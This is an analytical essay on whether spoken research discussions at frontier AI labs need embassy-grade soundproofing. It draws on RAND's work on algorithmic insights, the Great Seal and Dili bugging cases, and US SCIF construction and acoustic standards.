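# Whether spoken research discussions at AI labs warrant embassy-grade acoustic protection

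## Why talk at an AI lab could be worth stealing

Embassy-grade acoustic protection means holding confidential conversations in a soundproofed room where outside electronics are banned and security staff regularly search for hidden microphones. Governments build such rooms for diplomats and intelligence officers. Whether AI companies need them too depends on what their researchers say to each other. The companies that train the most capable models (the "frontier labs", including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) have two kinds of secret. One is the trained model's weights, a very large file of learned numbers. The other is knowledge of how to build a better model, which a researcher can sometimes pass on in casual conversation.

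Security planners first focused on protecting model weights. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, wrote a long study on this but left the know-how aside, partly because it looked harder to defend. A model's design is much less information than its weights, far more people need to know it, and it can leave "in the mind of an engineer". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes how attackers might obtain the know-how and what it would take to stop them.

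### What an algorithmic insight is

They call this know-how "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques, methods or design knowledge that materially improve an AI system, for instance by making it more capable or cheaper to run. The term covers both the idea and its working implementation, but not model weights, raw datasets or computer chips. It also excludes public knowledge, unless a lab has built it into a proprietary implementation.

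Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights into three families. Their examples all come from published research, so readers can see how large or small an insight is.

- **Training insights** change how developers build and train the model in the first place. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is one. Another is the "Chinchilla" result of 2022, which showed that many developers were spending a fixed computing budget badly and should train on more data instead of making the model so large. The finding fits in a sentence, though the experiments behind it do not.
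- **Post-training insights** improve a model after that first, expensive stage, often at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and further training steers it towards the kind they prefer.
- **Inference insights** concern the running of a finished model. Engineers can let a small model draft text for a large one to check, which speeds up the output. Some are tiny: researchers found that adding "let's think step by step" to a question could change how well certain models reasoned.

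Ideas like these have driven much of the field's progress. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months through better algorithms alone. Someone who steals weights gets one model that is ready to use, while someone who steals a training method must still train a model but can apply the method to every model they train afterwards. If someone had obtained RLHF before it was published, the advantage would have carried over from each generation of their models to the next.

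### What makes an insight easy to steal

Whether an eavesdropper can steal a secret depends most on its size. A tuning trick may take a few sentences to explain, while a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The number of people who know the secret also matters, and it may grow from three researchers to perhaps a hundred people once the engineers who run the training clusters need it.

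The same training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document, on a slide for executives and in its inventors' heads, and each copy can be stolen in a different way. Protecting speech guards against only one of these kinds of theft. Outsiders can also work out some insights by studying a model's answers or its speed. Once a company sells a model that visibly reasons before it answers, they know the general idea. A subtle change to the training procedure may leave no trace that outsiders could detect, so eavesdropping on the people who discuss it might be worth the effort.

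The insight's value to a thief also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how well it works on other models, hardware or tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before rivals find it or something better replaces it, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put at anything from weeks to years. Eavesdropping can still be worthwhile when shelf life is short, but a spy who needs a year to plant a microphone would have to want all the ideas discussed in the room over time rather than one in particular.

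Model weights are bulky, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's value and its size. The attention mechanism central to the transformer is compact, and participants in their expert workshop thought that an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. According to the transcript, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, there are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", and Amodei was sure that people were trying to steal them. Amodei named no example and was asking for government help against industrial espionage at the time, so the figure is better evidence of how a lab's leadership sees the problem than of what any one secret would sell for.

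### Half an hour of speech against a terabyte

The transcript of a meeting is far smaller than the weights of a large model. People in a meeting speak at about 150 words a minute, so thirty minutes of talk comes to 4,500 words. At six bytes a word (five letters and a space), that is 27 kilobytes of text. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte.

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 27,000 ≈ 37,000,000

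The weights are about 37 million times larger than the transcript. Speech carries about 15 bytes a second, so reading a terabyte of weights aloud would take roughly 2,100 years.

RAND noted that the size of frontier models makes copying them easier to monitor or prevent. A terabyte leaving a data centre is easy to notice in network traffic, and a lab can restrict the connections it would have to pass through. A half-hour conversation has no comparable protection.

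Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of near-term AI development, offers a rough yardstick for how much of a lab's important knowledge would fit into that half hour. Dean ranks a month's sensitive information by usefulness, takes the top 10 kilobytes, and treats a lab's defences as having failed if an attacker gets more than one kilobyte of it. Read aloud, ten kilobytes takes about eleven minutes and one kilobyte just over a minute. Dean compares that one kilobyte with two terabytes for a model's weights and puts the ratio at around a million, but the two figures give a ratio of about two billion. The kilobyte figures give an idea of the scale on which people who worry about this are thinking, but they are a modelling assumption, not a measurement of any lab's files, and some of the text might be code, which nobody reads out in meetings.

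The comparison overstates the value of eavesdropping, because bytes measure length and not usefulness, and most half hours at a lab are presumably about something other than its best secret. Large insights are also too long to convey in conversation. A pipeline of 30,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, would take 22 hours to dictate without a mistake. A listener could learn that a certain approach works, and perhaps the two or three settings that matter, but the thief's engineers would have to reconstruct the rest.

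Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a stolen training recipe is only worth having if the thief also has the computing power, data and talent to carry it out. A thief without them could still sell the idea to somebody better equipped, or use it to close one specific gap. But the natural customer for overheard research is an organisation that already trains large models and would understand fragments of conversation about them. That rules out most criminals, but not a state with a capable AI industry of its own.

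### Four ways to lose a conversation

Someone who wants to know what researchers said in a meeting can listen from outside the room, plant a device inside it, take over a device already there, or get a person to repeat it.

Someone can eavesdrop on a conversation without entering the building. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a handheld directional microphone with an effective range of 150 metres, though presumably in the open air and not through an office wall. They also cite a 2014 research demonstration at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which researchers filmed objects such as a crisp packet and a plant with a high-speed camera and recovered intelligible speech from the vibrations. This was not a spying case, but it shows that speech can be recovered through a window even when no sound gets through the glass.

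To plant a listening device, someone must get inside the building once, or have access to something that will be brought in. The device can then stay there and pick up the one research review or debugging session that matters whenever it happens, which is its main advantage over a person with a microphone across the street.

An attacker doesn't have to visit a meeting room to plant a microphone if the room already has one, and nearly all do, in phones, laptops, headsets, and speakerphones or video systems. In 2018 security researchers disclosed flaws in Crestron touch panels, then common in hotels and conference rooms, that an intruder could have used for covert monitoring. In late 2025 a flaw in a Google protocol for Bluetooth let strangers pair with other people's audio devices and eavesdrop through them. These are not known thefts from AI labs, but they involved the kind of equipment found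 in ordinary offices.

Finally, somebody who was in the room can repeat what they heard. They may take a bribe, give in to a threat or move to a competitor. They may also give information away without realising it, because a friendly stranger at a conference dinner knew how to steer the conversation. Intelligence officers call this elicitation. AI research is vulnerable to it because its culture rewards open discussion and even the people involved are often unsure what is publishable and what is secret. Dean estimated in 2025 that around 1,000 employees at a leading US lab had fairly broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory.

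A soundproof room solves only the first of these problems, listening from outside. It doesn't stop a planted microphone or a compromised phone inside the room. Even if the room also blocks radio signals, either device may be able to record now and transmit later. The lab therefore also needs a rule that phones stay outside, and it needs to control who enters and search the room regularly for planted devices. If someone joins by video from home, the room protects only one end of the conversation. Soundproofing also can't prevent a participant from repeating what was said. A short guest list helps with that, but a lab can keep one without building anything.

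### What "embassy-grade" means

This is why embassies use more than thick walls. The U.S. Department of State's *Definitions of Diplomatic Security Terms* (2003) describes an older design, the acoustic conference room, which blocked sound but not the electromagnetic signals that electronic equipment gives off. By then the department had stopped buying these rooms and was replacing them with "treated conference rooms", whose modular version also protects against escaping radio signals. Embassy staff may discuss classified matters only in controlled access areas. Searching for bugs is known as technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM). *Physical Security*, a page by the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), gives its purpose as detecting and nullifying the technologies that spies use to reach protected information. "Embassy grade" is shorthand for sound-isolating construction,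 a ban on outside electronics and regular bug sweeps, not an official standard that a company can buy. Radio shielding is often added but is not part of the minimum. The US government has separate, detailed construction rules for secure rooms inside the United States.

### Who might be listening

How much effort such a room deserves depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attackers into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each describing the resources behind one operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused the scale for insights.

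| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur, or an untargeted attack | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for an opening | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or industrial spies; also a lone insider | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
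| OC4 | Leading state-backed group, standard operation | 100, across several professions | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000, years ahead of public methods | Years | $1 billion |

The grades are rough thresholds along a continuum. Insiders are an odd fit at OC3 because they have far less money and skill than a syndicate but do have a pass to the building. They also don't need to eavesdrop on meetings they already attend.

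OC4 is the lowest grade whose description includes attackers trained in physical operations and human intelligence, which is spying through people. It also includes state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. Planting a device in a reasonably well-guarded office looks like work for that grade or the one above. Less capable attackers might succeed against a poorly guarded office. Dean, a forecaster, guessed that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal important insights from a lab with early-2025 security, which would put the job within an OC2 budget.

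Of the two state grades, a lab is also more likely to face OC4. Even the most capable states mount only a handful of OC5 operations, while RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can carry out more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. A lab would not have to be any state's top priority to attract one of these.

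## Bugged rooms in Moscow and Dili

In two well-documented cases, a state hid microphones in rooms where another country's senior officials talked. Soviet intelligence officers listened to American ambassadors in Moscow through a microphone in a wooden carving that hung on a wall for about seven years. In 2004 Australian officers bugged the cabinet offices in Dili, the capital of East Timor (officially Timor-Leste), a small, poor neighbour with which Australia was negotiating over oil and gas. The Dili case is closer to what an AI lab would face, because the spies were working in a foreign city and wanted information that was worth money.

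### The carving in the ambassador's study

In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. It hung in the study of Spaso House, the ambassador's residence, until September 1952. The listening device inside had no battery or wires. According to the CIA's *Compromise of the Great Seal*, it sent the sound of the room to a receiver only when someone in a car outside beamed a radio signal at the house. A searcher had almost nothing to detect when the beam was off. The device contained no iron, so metal detectors missed it.

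The Americans suspected a bug about a year before they found it. The U.S. Department of State's *History of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security* traces the first clue to the autumn of 1951, when a British military officer in Moscow picked up a conversation between two British diplomats on a radio receiver. An American officer then had the same experience at the US embassy. Security teams searched and found nothing. In early 1952 the embassy had Soviet workers remodel Spaso House for the next ambassador, George Kennan. Several more inspections also found nothing.

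Joseph Bezjian, a State Department technical security officer, thought the Soviets had removed their bugs before each search team arrived. In September he had the search equipment shipped separately and stayed at Spaso House for three days, posing as a guest. On the evening of the 12th, Kennan dictated an old diplomatic despatch that the government had already published, to give the listeners a reason to switch on the bug. Bezjian picked up the signal and followed it to the study. A passage from Kennan's memoirs, reprinted in *The Great Seal Bug Part 3*, describes a technician hacking at the brick wall behind the seal with a mason's hammer before breaking open the seal itself.

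The carving had two cavities. The smaller one held the device, and the FBI later determined that the larger one had once held an older, battery-powered bug. If someone swapped the bugs after 1945, they needed time alone with the carving, which would not have been hard to get because the house had Soviet servants and a Soviet caretaker, Sergei. The State Department later learned that Sergei had been helping to organise the bugging of the embassy since the 1930s.

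Nobody outside the Soviet services knows how useful the carving was to them. The CIA says the loss is difficult to determine, but assumes that a microphone in that room picked up a great deal of privileged information. It also picked up useless material, such as Kennan practising his Russian in the study at night by reading aloud from Voice of America scripts that attacked Soviet policy. He later wondered what the people listening had made of it.

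The US government kept the discovery secret for almost eight years. It wanted time to study the device and saw that the secret could be useful in a dispute. That dispute came in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane and complained to the UN Security Council. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador there, responded by showing the Council how the carving worked. He also announced that Americans had found more than 100 other hidden listening devices in their embassies and residences in the Soviet bloc, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Spies, Leaks, Bugs, and Diplomats*.

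### An embassy with microphones in the concrete

The Soviets later had a chance to bug an entire building. In 1979, Soviet workers began building a new eight-storey US embassy in Moscow with Soviet materials. Under a 1972 decision, much of it came as prefabricated modules from a Soviet site that Americans could not inspect, according to a 1987 NZPA-AFP report, *New Moscow compound riddled with 'bugs'*.

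In August 1985 the State Department locked the Soviet workers out. Its officials had found that someone had altered the steel bars in the concrete pillars to serve as antennae, and had caught workers putting objects into the concrete. *Cleaning the Bug House*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that alongside the bugs the workers had thrown in unconnected diodes, wrenches and pipes to frustrate scanners and metal detectors.

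"We knew the Soviets were going to bug us," Robert Lamb, the State Department's head of diplomatic security, told Congress in 1987, in testimony quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State*. Lamb said the Americans had also had a strategy for finding the devices. But they had let the Soviets pour the concrete, and searching it afterwards was far harder than guarding it would have been. In 1990 the GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed a State Department estimate of $270 million to demolish the building, then about 65 per cent complete, and build a new one. The department eventually chose to replace only the upper floors, using American materials and American workers with Top Secret clearances, and Congress set aside $240 million for this.

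After this, the State Department guarded construction as well as finished rooms. It sent security managers and cleared American guards to building sites, along with navy construction specialists who checked the work for tampering. From 1987 it also required secure transport for everything that went into a new or upgraded post, including the furniture. In 1984 the Americans had already found bugs in typewriters shipped unsecured to the Moscow embassy. The typewriters had been transmitting intelligence for years, according to a passage from the Congressional Record on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (1990).

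Guards can fail too. In 1987 two US Marines confessed to letting Soviet agents into the secure upper floors of the existing embassy. One withdrew his confession, and only the other was convicted of espionage. The department could no longer trust anything on those floors, so it shipped 120 crates of communications equipment and the embassy's secure conference rooms back to Washington for inspection. Classified communications resumed about a year later.

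A lab that built a protected room would have a much smaller version of the same problem. It would need to know who built the walls and who had been alone in the room since.

### The cabinet offices in Dili

In 2004 East Timor, independent for only two years, was negotiating a treaty with Australia over oil and gas fields worth billions of dollars. Australia was also paying to renovate the government offices in Dili. Bernard Collaery, a lawyer for East Timor, said in a radio programme reproduced by the Asia Pacific Solidarity Network (2014) that the head of the Australian Secret Intelligence Service (ASIS) and a deputy sent technicians to Dili under cover of the aid project, and that the technicians put listening devices into the new walls.

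The Australian government had not officially acknowledged the operation by 2018, so the public details come from Collaery, journalists and people on the East Timorese side. But Australian prosecutors charged two people with offences over its disclosure, which suggests there was something to disclose. It is unclear how long the devices stayed in use.

The main target was the strategy of the prime minister, Mari Alkatiri, and the negotiating team. Peter Galbraith, an American diplomat who led that team, took instructions from the prime minister and knew the lowest offer East Timor would accept. In Asia Pacific Solidarity Network's *Did the walls have ears* (2014), Galbraith calls that knowledge "incredibly valuable" because the negotiations were essentially about money. A listener could also learn where the East Timorese disagreed and exploit those disagreements. According to Willheim, in *The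 saga of Bernard Collaery and Witness K*, the sound reportedly went to a listening post, and someone delivered the transcripts by hand to Australia's negotiators.

A negotiator's lowest acceptable offer takes one sentence to say, and the other side can use it the next morning. A research idea may be just as short, but someone who overhears it still has to build something with it.

The financial value of the Dili operation is hard to estimate. East Timor later estimated that it had lost $5 billion to Australian companies under the treaty the two countries signed in 2006. It might have lost much of that without the bugging, because Australia was far stronger and had withdrawn in 2002 from international procedures that could have imposed a sea boundary on it. But the bugging did not need to cause much of the loss to be worthwhile. One per cent of $5 billion is $50 million, five times the maximum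 budget for an OC4 operation on RAND's scale.

The operation was also commercial spying by a state. In an interview reproduced by the Asia Pacific Solidarity Network (2015), Galbraith described the talks as essentially commercial and said the spying had served the Australian Treasury and the oil companies. A government willing to bug a friendly neighbour's cabinet over gas revenue would presumably have no objection in principle to bugging a technology company.

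East Timor's government had learned of the bugging by the end of 2012, because the former ASIS officer who led the operation, known publicly only as Witness K, came forward. Witness K did so after learning that Alexander Downer, the foreign minister in 2004, had become an adviser to an oil company that stood to gain from the treaty. Other ASIS officers had also been uneasy about the operation, according to Lateline's *Matter of death and life* (2015), an Australian television report. In April 2013 East Timor began arbitration to have the treaty declared invalid, and it accused Australia of bugging hotels in Australia as well as offices in Dili, according to La'o Hamutuk, a Timorese research organisation.

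Australian security officers raided the homes of Witness K and Collaery that December and took documents. In June 2018 an independent member of parliament revealed that both faced criminal charges, in a speech reprinted as *The bugging of East Timor cabinet rooms* (Wilkie, 2018). The charges were under the Intelligence Services Act, according to the Law Council of Australia's *Witness K/Collaery prosecution* (2018). Witness K pleaded guilty and received a suspended sentence, and the government dropped the case against Collaery in 2022. By then Australia and East Timor had signed a new treaty, under which East Timor expected at least 70 per cent of the revenue.

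### What a spy loses by working abroad

In Moscow the Soviet services had the practical advantages of working in their own capital. They supplied the workmen and the caretaker, and they could park a car outside the American ambassador's house for as long as they liked. The local police would not arrest anyone the Americans caught.

A foreign service in San Francisco or London has none of these advantages. It must rent the flat across the street under a false name and get its own people past reception, and the local security service may be watching them. Other Cold War bugging operations also relied on the host. When the CIA tried to bug the Soviet ambassador's office in The Hague in the 1950s, it worked with the Dutch security service. Even a host can fail, as the FBI did with the tunnel it started to dig under the new Soviet embassy in Washington in 1977. The tunnel leaked, and the diggers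 did not know the building's layout well enough.

The Dili case shows that an intelligence service can bug a building outside its own country if it controls the builders. Australia did not control the police or the streets there, but it was paying for the renovation, and a two-year-old government could hardly vet the contractors. A rich AI company is better placed because it chooses and pays its own builders. But a fast-growing company often takes on new office space, and much of the work there goes to subcontractors, cleaners and video equipment installers whom its researchers never meet. A foreign service would need to place or recruit only one of these workers to bug an office.

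A lab loses the protection of home ground when its staff work abroad. A local security service can put pressure on a foreign office's landlord, telephone company or cleaners, or on a hotel where researchers are staying for a conference. East Timor's complaint about the Australian hotels concerned this situation, although Australia was friendly and gave it aid.

From 1990, the State Department dealt with this by rating each of its posts separately for the threat from human spies and from technical devices such as bugs, and setting security standards to match. It did so partly because its budget was shrinking and it could no longer afford to avoid every risk everywhere. A lab could do something similar cheaply by not discussing its most valuable research in certain countries, which would be somewhat inconvenient but require no construction.

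### Why there are so few known cases

No theft of AI research by planted microphone is publicly known. The known thefts from AI companies involved employees or hackers. Well-documented cases of spies bugging any company's rooms for technical secrets are also scarce. Dili may be the closest good example, though the target there was a government.

One possible explanation is that spies rarely need to bug a lab. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to the most capable states. An intelligence service that already has a source among the researchers can ask that person what was said in a meeting, and will get a better answer than a microphone would provide because the source can explain what the others meant.

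But bugs could also be in use without anyone outside hearing of them. A successful bug stays hidden, and it doesn't leave the kind of record a hacker may leave in a company's computer logs. A victim who finds one has reasons to keep quiet, as the Americans did in 1952. A company might worry about alarming customers and investors, or the authorities might ask it to leave the device in place while they find out who is listening. People on the spies' side who speak up may be prosecuted, as Witness K was.

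The American cases show that a government can know of far more listening devices than it makes public. Before Lodge spoke in 1960, the US government had found more than 100 and had kept even its most famous discovery secret for eight years. It found so many because it had people looking, and an organisation that never searched would have found none of them. The State Department's security office employed one technical engineer in 1948 and 15 by 1961, and in those years its engineers found more than 95 per cent of the listening devices that US agencies discovered.

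The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that labs are not bugged. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a particular lab has been bugged, and that a bug would have had a one in ten chance of becoming public by now. These numbers are invented, but they show how little the silence should change that person's mind:

0.30 × 0.90 ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70) ≈ 0.28

The estimate falls from 30 to 28 per cent. If a bug had an even chance of becoming known, it would fall to about 18 per cent. The initial 30 per cent still has to be based on other considerations, such as what an attacker would gain and how hard the office is to enter. The silence isn't evidence that the office is bugged, either, because anyone who attributes it to very skilled spies could say the same of any office in the world.

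### Listening to two thousand hours of meetings

After planting a microphone, an intelligence service used to need somebody to listen to it. This was manageable in Dili because the Australians knew what they wanted to hear and roughly when the East Timorese would discuss it, and the negotiators who received the transcripts already understood the subject.

Research talk is harder to search. A useful remark might come in a planning meeting or during an argument about a failed experiment, and a listener without training in machine learning would probably not recognise it. If people talk in a meeting room for eight hours a day, that makes about 2,000 hours in a working year. One person would need the whole year to listen to it once, and several times as long to transcribe it. That person would also need good English and enough expertise to do research instead, so the job would be a poor use of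 someone the state's own AI industry wants to hire.

Speech recognition and language models have removed most of this cost. At 150 words a minute, 2,000 hours of speech comes to 18 million words, or about 108 megabytes of text. In 2023 OpenAI was already selling automatic transcription for 0.6 cents a minute, and at that price the whole year costs $720:

2,000 hours × 60 minutes × $0.006 = $720

A language model can then read the transcript and pick out passages that seem to describe unpublished methods. Eighteen million words is roughly 24 million tokens, the word fragments that companies use to price their models. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, one complete reading costs $120. A spy service would not send stolen recordings to a commercial company, but it could run similar software on its own computers for a tiny fraction of the cost of planting the device.

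The results would be imperfect. A microphone inside a wall picks up muffled voices, and researchers interrupt each other, use nicknames for projects and point at whiteboards, which an audio recording doesn't capture. Software that transcribes a setting of 0.01 as 0.1 could waste an expensive experiment. But the software only has to find the twenty minutes in a month that an expert should listen to, and the expert can replay those as often as necessary. The service can also keep the recordings, so if it learns a year later that a certain project name mattered, it can search all of them for that name.

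This changes the case for bugging an AI lab more than it would have for Dili, where the valuable meetings were few and easy to identify. It also makes poor recordings from many places more useful, including from hacked phones and laptops. Most of the remaining cost and risk of a planted microphone lies in getting it into the room and keeping it hidden, and cheaper software does little to reduce either.

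## The US secure-room standard and how it keeps speech in

The US government publishes a detailed standard for the rooms where its staff and contractors discuss highly classified intelligence. Such a room is called a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that the government restricts to people cleared for that subject. A SCIF can be a single meeting room or a whole building. An AI lab that wanted to protect its research meetings would probably start from this standard, because anyone can download it and many American builders know it. Some security proposals for AI labs also refer to it.

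The rules come in three documents. The first is a short directive, Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in May 2010. It requires every such facility (SCIF) that an intelligence agency accredits to meet the same physical and technical requirements. The second, ICS 705-1, sets those requirements. The third and longest explains how to build and run a room that meets them, and its 2021 version is the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). Uniform rules were partly meant to let agencies share rooms. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities* (2010), each agency has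 to accept a SCIF that another has accredited.

### Walls, doors, ducts and windows

Many office partitions stop at the suspended ceiling, so sound travels over them into the next room. A SCIF's walls must run from the structural floor slab to the structural slab above, and the floor and ceiling must block as much sound as the walls do.

The basic wall in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's specification is fairly ordinary, with metal or wooden studs, one layer of 16 mm plasterboard on the outside, two on the inside, and 89 mm of sound-absorbing fill in between. Builders stagger the joints of the two inner layers so that no crack runs straight through, and they seal the wall where it meets the slabs. They also finish and paint its full height, including the part above the suspended ceiling, which makes it easier to notice if someone has cut into it. Some rooms where people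 leave classified papers out overnight also need steel mesh or plywood inside the wall, which slows down a burglar but does little to block sound.

The door is usually the weak point because it needs clearance around its edges to open. It must be solid wood or steel, about 44 mm thick, with an automatic closer, and it must meet the same acoustic standard as the wall. In practice, this means rubber seals around the frame and another that presses against the floor. Where there is space, the specification recommends a vestibule, which blocks the view into the room and puts more material between the people talking and the corridor.

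Air ducts can carry voices a long way. A typical solution is a Z-shaped duct with an absorbent lining, so that sound has to turn two corners. A duct opening larger than about 620 square centimetres also needs steel bars or a grille to keep people from climbing through, and a hatch for checking them. Builders must keep pipes and cables through the walls to a minimum and fill the gaps around them. Pipes and cables that serve other parts of the building should not cross the room at all. Power sockets go on the surface of the wall, because cutting a box into the plasterboard would leave a thin spot.

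Planners should avoid windows if they can. Any that remain must not open, must block sound and the view from outside, and must have an alarm if they are within 18 feet (5.5 metres) of the ground. The glass-walled meeting rooms common in technology companies would not meet these requirements.

### How much sound has to stay inside

The sound transmission class (STC) of a wall, door or window is roughly the number of decibels by which it reduces speech-range sound passing through it. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center sets two acoustic grades for SCIFs.

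| Grade | Minimum STC | What a person outside would hear | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound Group 3 | 45 | Loud speech faintly, without understanding it; normal speech is unintelligible | Any room for classified discussion |
| Sound Group 4 | 50 | Loud singing, brass music or a radio at full volume, faintly or not at all | Rooms with amplified speech, such as conference centres and video-meeting rooms |

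Suppose a researcher is talking fairly firmly, at about 65 decibels, behind an STC 45 wall:

65 − 45 = 20 dB

Background noise in an office, from ventilation, computers and distant voices, is about 35 to 40 decibels. The speech reaching the next room is 15 to 20 decibels quieter than that, so a colleague there would not hear it. If the researcher starts arguing at 75 decibels, 30 decibels reach the colleague, which is still below the background. But a loudspeaker at 85 decibels would produce 40 next door, and the colleague might follow some of what is said. A room for video calls therefore needs the higher grade, which would reduce the level next door to 35.

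Now suppose the wall is 10 square metres and contains a door that is 90 centimetres wide, with a one-centimetre gap underneath. The decibel scale is logarithmic, and an STC 45 wall lets through about one part in 32,000 of the sound energy that reaches it. The gap lets through everything. It takes up less than a thousandth of the wall's area, but about 28 times as much sound gets through it as through all the rest. Averaged over the whole wall, the share that gets through is:

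(10 × 0.0000316 + 0.009 × 1) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.00093

That is a reduction of only 30 decibels, so the researcher's ordinary speech now reaches the next room at 35:

65 − 30 = 35 dB

This is as loud as the background noise in a quiet office, and someone who stopped to listen could follow much of the conversation, more easily if they stood next to the door. These calculations ignore the size and furnishing of the two rooms, which can shift the result by a few decibels. Even so, a lab that paid for heavy walls and kept its old door would have wasted most of the money.

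For this reason, inspectors test the finished room rather than rely on the materials' ratings. With the doors closed, they place a loudspeaker six feet from the wall and four feet off the floor, and measure the sound level outside at many points. They may also rate the finished room by its noise isolation class, which must be 40 for Sound Group 3 and 45 for Sound Group 4. Both figures are five points below the required STC ratings, presumably because a wall on site seldom performs as well as a laboratory sample.

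### What the rating leaves out

STC reduces a wall's performance at many pitches to one number, so two walls with the same rating can perform differently at a particular pitch. It ignores the lowest bass, which matters more for music than for understanding speech. It also covers only a single wall or door, not the routes sound can take around it, such as a shared floor slab or a duct.

The bigger omission is a listener with equipment, because the Sound Group descriptions cover only what people can hear with their own ears. The speech in the example is still present at 20 decibels. A contact microphone on the far side of the wall picks up the wall's vibrations directly, and software can remove some of the steady background noise from a recording. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the acoustic rules exist to stop people from accidentally overhearing classified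 conversations and are "not intended to protect against deliberate technical interception of audio emanations".

People who work with SCIFs sometimes make much stronger claims. Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, an introduction for newcomers to the security industry, calls a properly built SCIF "immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping techniques". Fisher, who manages facilities security at Honeywell Aerospace, was describing the complete room, including radio shielding, but the claim still goes well beyond what the government promises for the walls. Soundproofing alone would protect a lab mainly against people listening from the corridor.

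Sound masking can partly close this gap. Loudspeakers, or small devices that shake a surface, add noise at the doors, windows, walls and ducts where speech might escape. The noise has to be louder than the conversation, and the installer raises the volume until nobody outside can understand the speech. In the specification, masking is a remedy for a room that fails to reach its Sound Group, but it can also hinder someone with a contact microphone, because the noise and the speech shake the same wall. The noise generator must not contain a radio receiver or a working recording function. A fence or controlled zone is another remedy, because it can keep people too far away to hear anything.

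### Alarms, phones and bug sweeps

The other rules mostly control who and what gets into the room. An empty SCIF must have its alarm on, with motion sensors inside and switches on the doors. Guards must respond within 15 minutes, or within five if people leave classified material out and the building has no other layers of security. They treat every alarm as a break-in until they know otherwise. If a system gives more than one false alarm in 30 days, a technician has to find out why. These rules protect conversations as well as documents, since an intruder alone in the room for ten minutes could leave a microphone behind. The alarm system may not include microphones or cameras unless the official responsible for the room approves them and adds safeguards.

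During the day, someone may watch the entrance and recognise people by sight. Otherwise visitors must pass two of three checks: a badge, a PIN or a biometric scan such as a fingerprint.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center sorts portable electronics by risk. A pocket calculator is low-risk and is allowed in secure rooms. A smartphone is high-risk because it can both record and transmit. In the United States, officials can allow a government or contractor smartphone inside for official work, with safeguards, but personal smartphones must stay outside. Hearing aids and other medical devices need a technical review before they are allowed in.

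The standard also covers equipment that stays in the room. Staff normally may not use speakerphones on ordinary telephone lines, and they must disconnect cameras for unclassified video meetings when the cameras are not in use. A loudspeaker can work as a microphone if someone taps its wires, so fire-announcement loudspeakers need an amplifier designed to pass sound only into the room.

Only teams that the government employs or sponsors may search a SCIF for bugs. A separate directive, ICD 702, covers these sweeps. The construction specification sets no regular interval for them, but it requires a general security inspection at least every five years and a self-inspection every year. A lab outside the government system would have to hire a commercial sweep team and decide how often to schedule sweeps. It would also have to trust the team, which would spend hours alone in its most sensitive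 room with access to the walls, furniture and wiring.

### Who can get a room accredited

A room becomes a SCIF only when an accrediting official from a government agency approves it. Before construction starts, the official approves the concept, the design and a plan for securing the building work. A site security manager then inspects the work during construction. In the United States, the builders should be American companies using American citizens, though the official can allow some exceptions. Afterwards, the official reviews the documents and usually walks through the finished room. Bonham and Brown, who design SCIFs for the engineering company AECOM, note in *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* that officials interpret the rules differently, so a design that one accepts may not satisfy another.

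A private company can't get accreditation without a government sponsor. Many companies own SCIFs for government work and pass the cost on to their government customers. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, complains that other agencies need special permission to share these rooms, which wastes time and money. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) states that only SCI requires a SCIF, and that other Top Secret information does not. A lab's unpublished training method is a trade secret, not government intelligence, so no agency would have a reason to sponsor a room for it.

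An organisation can use an accredited facility without building one. The 2025 National Defense Authorization Act, an annual law on defence policy, set up a pilot programme that lets small contractors and universities do classified work in a service provider's facility, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). ODNI has also looked for companies to run shared SCIFs. Both schemes are for classified work. A lab with a defence contract might already have a SCIF, but using it for the lab's own research meetings would be awkward because colleagues without a clearance would need an escort the whole time. Many AI researchers are not American citizens and could not easily get a clearance.

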